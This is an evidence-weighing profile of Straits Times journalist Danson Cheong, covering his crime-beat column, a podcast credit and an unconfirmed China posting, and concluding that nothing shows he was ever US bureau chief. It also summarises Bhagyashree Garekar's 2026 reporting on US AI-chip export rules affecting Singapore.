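# Danson Cheong of The Straits Times: career and the question of the US bureau chief post

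## Cheong's career in Singapore and China: own account, credits and bylines

Danson Cheong is a journalist at The Straits Times. He covered crime there as a rookie and was credited as executive producer of one of its podcasts in 2026. The Straits Times, which dates from 1845, is Singapore's main English-language daily. SPH Media publishes it in print and online.

A reporter's beat is the subject or place he or she covers regularly, such as crime, health or China. A byline names an article's author, and at The Straits Times it often includes a job title and sometimes a city. In *Battle against the bug*, the March 2020 issue of The Straits Times' Asia Report magazine, Walter Sim is credited as Japan correspondent in Tokyo, which is good evidence of a foreign posting. Salma Khalik is credited as senior health correspondent with no city, so that byline shows only a beat.

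A staff page is a newspaper's own web page about one of its journalists. The Straits Times' *Bhagyashree Garekar*, its page for the US bureau chief as of September 2026, has the usual job title, short biography with earlier posts and list of recent articles.

### The crime beat

The fullest account of Cheong's early career is Cheong's own column, *What I have learnt after a decade in news*, which The Straits Times ran on 29 December 2024 (Cheong, 2024). It looks back on ten years as a full-time journalist, which puts the start in 2014. Cheong covered crime early in that decade.

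Much of the column's opening is about Block 9 of the Singapore General Hospital on Outram Road, which houses the mortuary of the Health Sciences Authority, a government agency. Relatives go there to collect the bodies of people who died violently or unnaturally, or whose cause of death is not yet known. Cheong spent many mornings outside, asking those relatives how the person had died. A reporter who waited there would probably find a relative or friend of someone who had died in a murder, traffic accident or other mishap, but getting them to talk was hard, especially for a beginner. The newspaper has since stopped sending reporters there every day.

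Cheong dreaded the assignments but defends them in the column on the grounds that the public has an interest in knowing what crimes happen, and that a story with a person in it conveys more than a bare report. Still, Cheong found something invasive and transactional in asking grieving people to relive a death, then turning their answers into stories that drew clicks. This conflict leads to the first of the column's three lessons, "Don't let the journalist muscle out the human being." The line under the headline makes the same point and adds that the biggest prize in the job is the feeling of having done some good.

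This personal essay, written years after the events, is strong evidence that Cheong worked the crime beat and of how Cheong came to see the work. It is much weaker evidence for dates, since Cheong writes only that the mortuary mornings were "years ago".

### The podcast credit

Cheong is also credited as executive producer on eight consecutive episodes of *The Usual Place*, from 19 March to about 7 May 2026. Correspondent Natasha Ann Zachariah hosts the weekly Straits Times podcast, which covers current affairs.

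An executive producer usually has overall charge of a programme, which can include approving subjects and assigning staff, and is responsible for the result. Other producers tend to do more of the daily work of finding guests and preparing questions. The credits list names and titles but not duties, so it is unclear how closely Cheong's job followed this pattern. Cheong's colleagues were credited in different roles. Elizabeth Law was editorial producer on the six episodes up to 23 April, and Law and Zachariah shared a producers' credit on the next two. Other people filmed and edited the show.

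The subjects were mostly domestic, including repairs to ageing condominiums, a new deposit scheme for drink containers, private health insurance, manners on trains, and whether a high-stakes school examination for 12-year-olds puts people off having children. Only the 9 April episode started from foreign news, the war in Iran, and its two guests, both economists, discussed how the war would affect Singapore. The credit therefore links Cheong to a programme about Singapore in those weeks. It does not establish where Cheong was based, and a producer can work on a podcast alongside other reporting.

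### The China posting

It is unconfirmed whether Cheong ever worked as a correspondent in China. A byline with a title and a Chinese city would confirm this, as Sim's byline does for Tokyo.

The available records of The Straits Times' China staff from 2018 to 2020 concern people other than Cheong. Tan Dawn Wei became China bureau chief in November 2018, according to her staff page at the newspaper. Lim Yan Liang was China correspondent for three years until 2020, according to a short biography on the website of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In the March 2020 magazine, Tan has the byline on the main report on China's response to the coronavirus, written from Beijing, and Benjamin Kang Lim, the global affairs correspondent, has the byline on an article about traditional Chinese medicine.

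None of this is strong evidence against a posting. Tan's staff page describes her as leading "a team of correspondents" but doesn't name them, so there could have been others. Lim's departure in 2020 may also have left a vacancy. Even a signed article may not credit every reporter. Tan's report mentions that The Straits Times interviewed residents in Wuhan on 10 January 2020 but doesn't identify who did the interviews.

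Danson Cheong can be confused with Ching Cheong, an earlier journalist, born in 1949, who also covered China for The Straits Times. Chinese authorities detained Ching Cheong in April 2005 on allegations of spying for Taiwan, and he received a five-year sentence in August 2006. He left prison in February 2008, about six years before Danson Cheong became a full-time journalist.

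## The US bureau chief post and coverage of AI and chips from Washington

There is no confirmation that Danson Cheong has ever been US bureau chief of The Straits Times. Bhagyashree Garekar held the title in late 2026 and was also writing about American policy on AI chips.

### Who has held the post

The US bureau chief heads the newspaper's reporting from the United States and, judging by Garekar's output, does plenty of it in person.

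Nirmal Ghosh held the post before her. *Nirmal Ghosh*, an undated biography on the website of the Conference Board, a business research group, lists him as US bureau chief in Washington. He had been a foreign correspondent since 1994, in Manila, New Delhi and Bangkok. The latest event in the biography is a reporting fellowship in autumn 2016, so he held the title then or later.

It is unclear when Garekar took over. She was the newspaper's US correspondent during the Bush and Obama administrations and its foreign editor from 2020 to 2023. She probably didn't run the foreign desk and the US bureau at once, so 2023 is the likely earliest date. By May 2024 she was interviewing senior American diplomats about South-east Asia for *US remains 'a true believer' in Asean* (Garekar, 2024). A year later, her article about President Donald Trump's choice of ambassador, *Likely US envoy to Singapore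 'has deep ties to region'* (2025), was datelined Washington. Neither byline includes a job title, so these articles help date her return to American news but not her promotion.

The firm evidence is from 2026. Garekar's title is "US Bureau Chief" both on her Straits Times staff page, in a copy stored on 13 September, and in the author's note under *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (2026), which she wrote for the website's 1 December edition. The note repeats a short description from the staff page word for word, so it is probably standard text that goes under all her articles, and such text can stay up for a while after someone changes jobs. Still, the note is the newest evidence about who holds the post, and it suggests that Garekar does.

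### Whether Cheong was appointed

Web searches for Cheong's name found no US job title, appointment notice or article from the United States. The only signed piece they found was Cheong's December 2024 column. An announcement from SPH Media or the trade press could still exist, so the searches neither confirm nor rule out the appointment, and they found no date for it.

Garekar's title means that Cheong was not US bureau chief in September 2026 or at the start of December, unless the newspaper's pages were out of date. But the years between Ghosh's biography and Garekar's return to American news are poorly documented, and someone could have succeeded Garekar after 1 December.

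Only a title next to Cheong's name would be good evidence that Cheong held the post of US bureau chief. An article by Cheong from Washington wouldn't be enough, because other reporters also file from there. When the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, Michelle Ng (2026) did the street reporting in *On the ground in Washington* and took a photograph outside Xi's hotel, but Garekar was bureau chief. The bureau chief also files from elsewhere, as Garekar did with her two reports on chip policy in November and December, which came from Philadelphia and Singapore.

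The lack of American articles also leaves no work by Cheong to assess on AI policy, technology companies, chip export controls or US-China competition, and no basis for attributing views on those subjects to Cheong.

### What the beat involved in late 2026

Garekar's recent work gives a fair idea of the job. Of the ten latest articles on her staff page in mid-September, five were about elections and party politics, including one on voter anger over AI and data centres in battleground states such as Pennsylvania. Two others were about trade, two about American history and how it is remembered, and one about a Singaporean start-up.

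The job also included covering relations with China. In *'Pandas are cute but US needs rare earth magnets'* (2026), an analysis of Trump's September meeting with Xi, Garekar found plenty of diplomatic spectacle but no major breakthrough on trade, Taiwan or rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. She thought later meetings that year might achieve more.

Chips became a much bigger story on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department announced a new rule on Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad. American export controls already stopped firms from selling advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could rent the same computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country, and until that day the data centre could legally provide it. Garekar explained the change in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), which The Straits Times published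 online within hours.

The rule has two main parts:

- **Licences.** Companies need permission from the Commerce Department to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.
- **Remote access.** Data centres in Singapore have to check who ultimately owns their customers, so that a company in China can't get computing power through a subsidiary or shell company. The check also covers owners in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia.

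American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google get exemptions, while Singaporean and other non-American operators face strict licensing. Garekar called this a "two-tier operating environment". Online retailers and social media companies, including TikTok's local operations, have a separate, narrow exemption.

Singapore has a lot at stake because it is a regional centre for technology and trade. Garekar warned that the rule could end South-east Asia's boom in data centres. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), an explainer from another Singaporean news outlet, also linked the rule to a loophole that Chinese firms were using.

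Megaspeed International, one of the companies at the centre of the dispute, is also Singaporean. It bought billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker, and built data centres across the region. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating whether it broke their laws, including by sending restricted chips to China.

Several journalists shared the coverage, and Cheong has no byline on the articles described here. Ng Wei Kai (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said the government was discussing the rule's scope with American officials and wanted legitimate businesses to keep their access to AI infrastructure. A day later, Tham Yuen-C (2026) reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks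 on AI chip use* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use the chips, and had promised firm action against companies that use Singapore to get around the controls.

Garekar covered the subject again on 1 December, reporting on a briefing by Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs. Helberg said that trustworthy buyers would keep their access to American technology and that Washington wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centres. He explained US concern about remote use by saying that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question".

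The briefing is good evidence of the message the State Department wanted to send, but weaker evidence of how easily Singaporean companies will get licences, because the Commerce Department makes those decisions. Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation but left out a complaint in Garekar's November report. Singapore's home affairs ministry had said that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its own investigations, despite repeated requests.

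Garekar's two reports differ on when the rule takes effect. In November she wrote that it would take effect 90 days after its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which would be mid-February 2027 at the earliest. On 1 December she wrote that exporters "now need" a licence. The licensing requirement may have started before the ban on remote access, or the later wording may be loose.

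Lim Min Zhang (2026) wrote about the effect on China in the newspaper's opinion pages. The article, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, opened with reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had put new limits on non-paying users in November to save scarce computing power.
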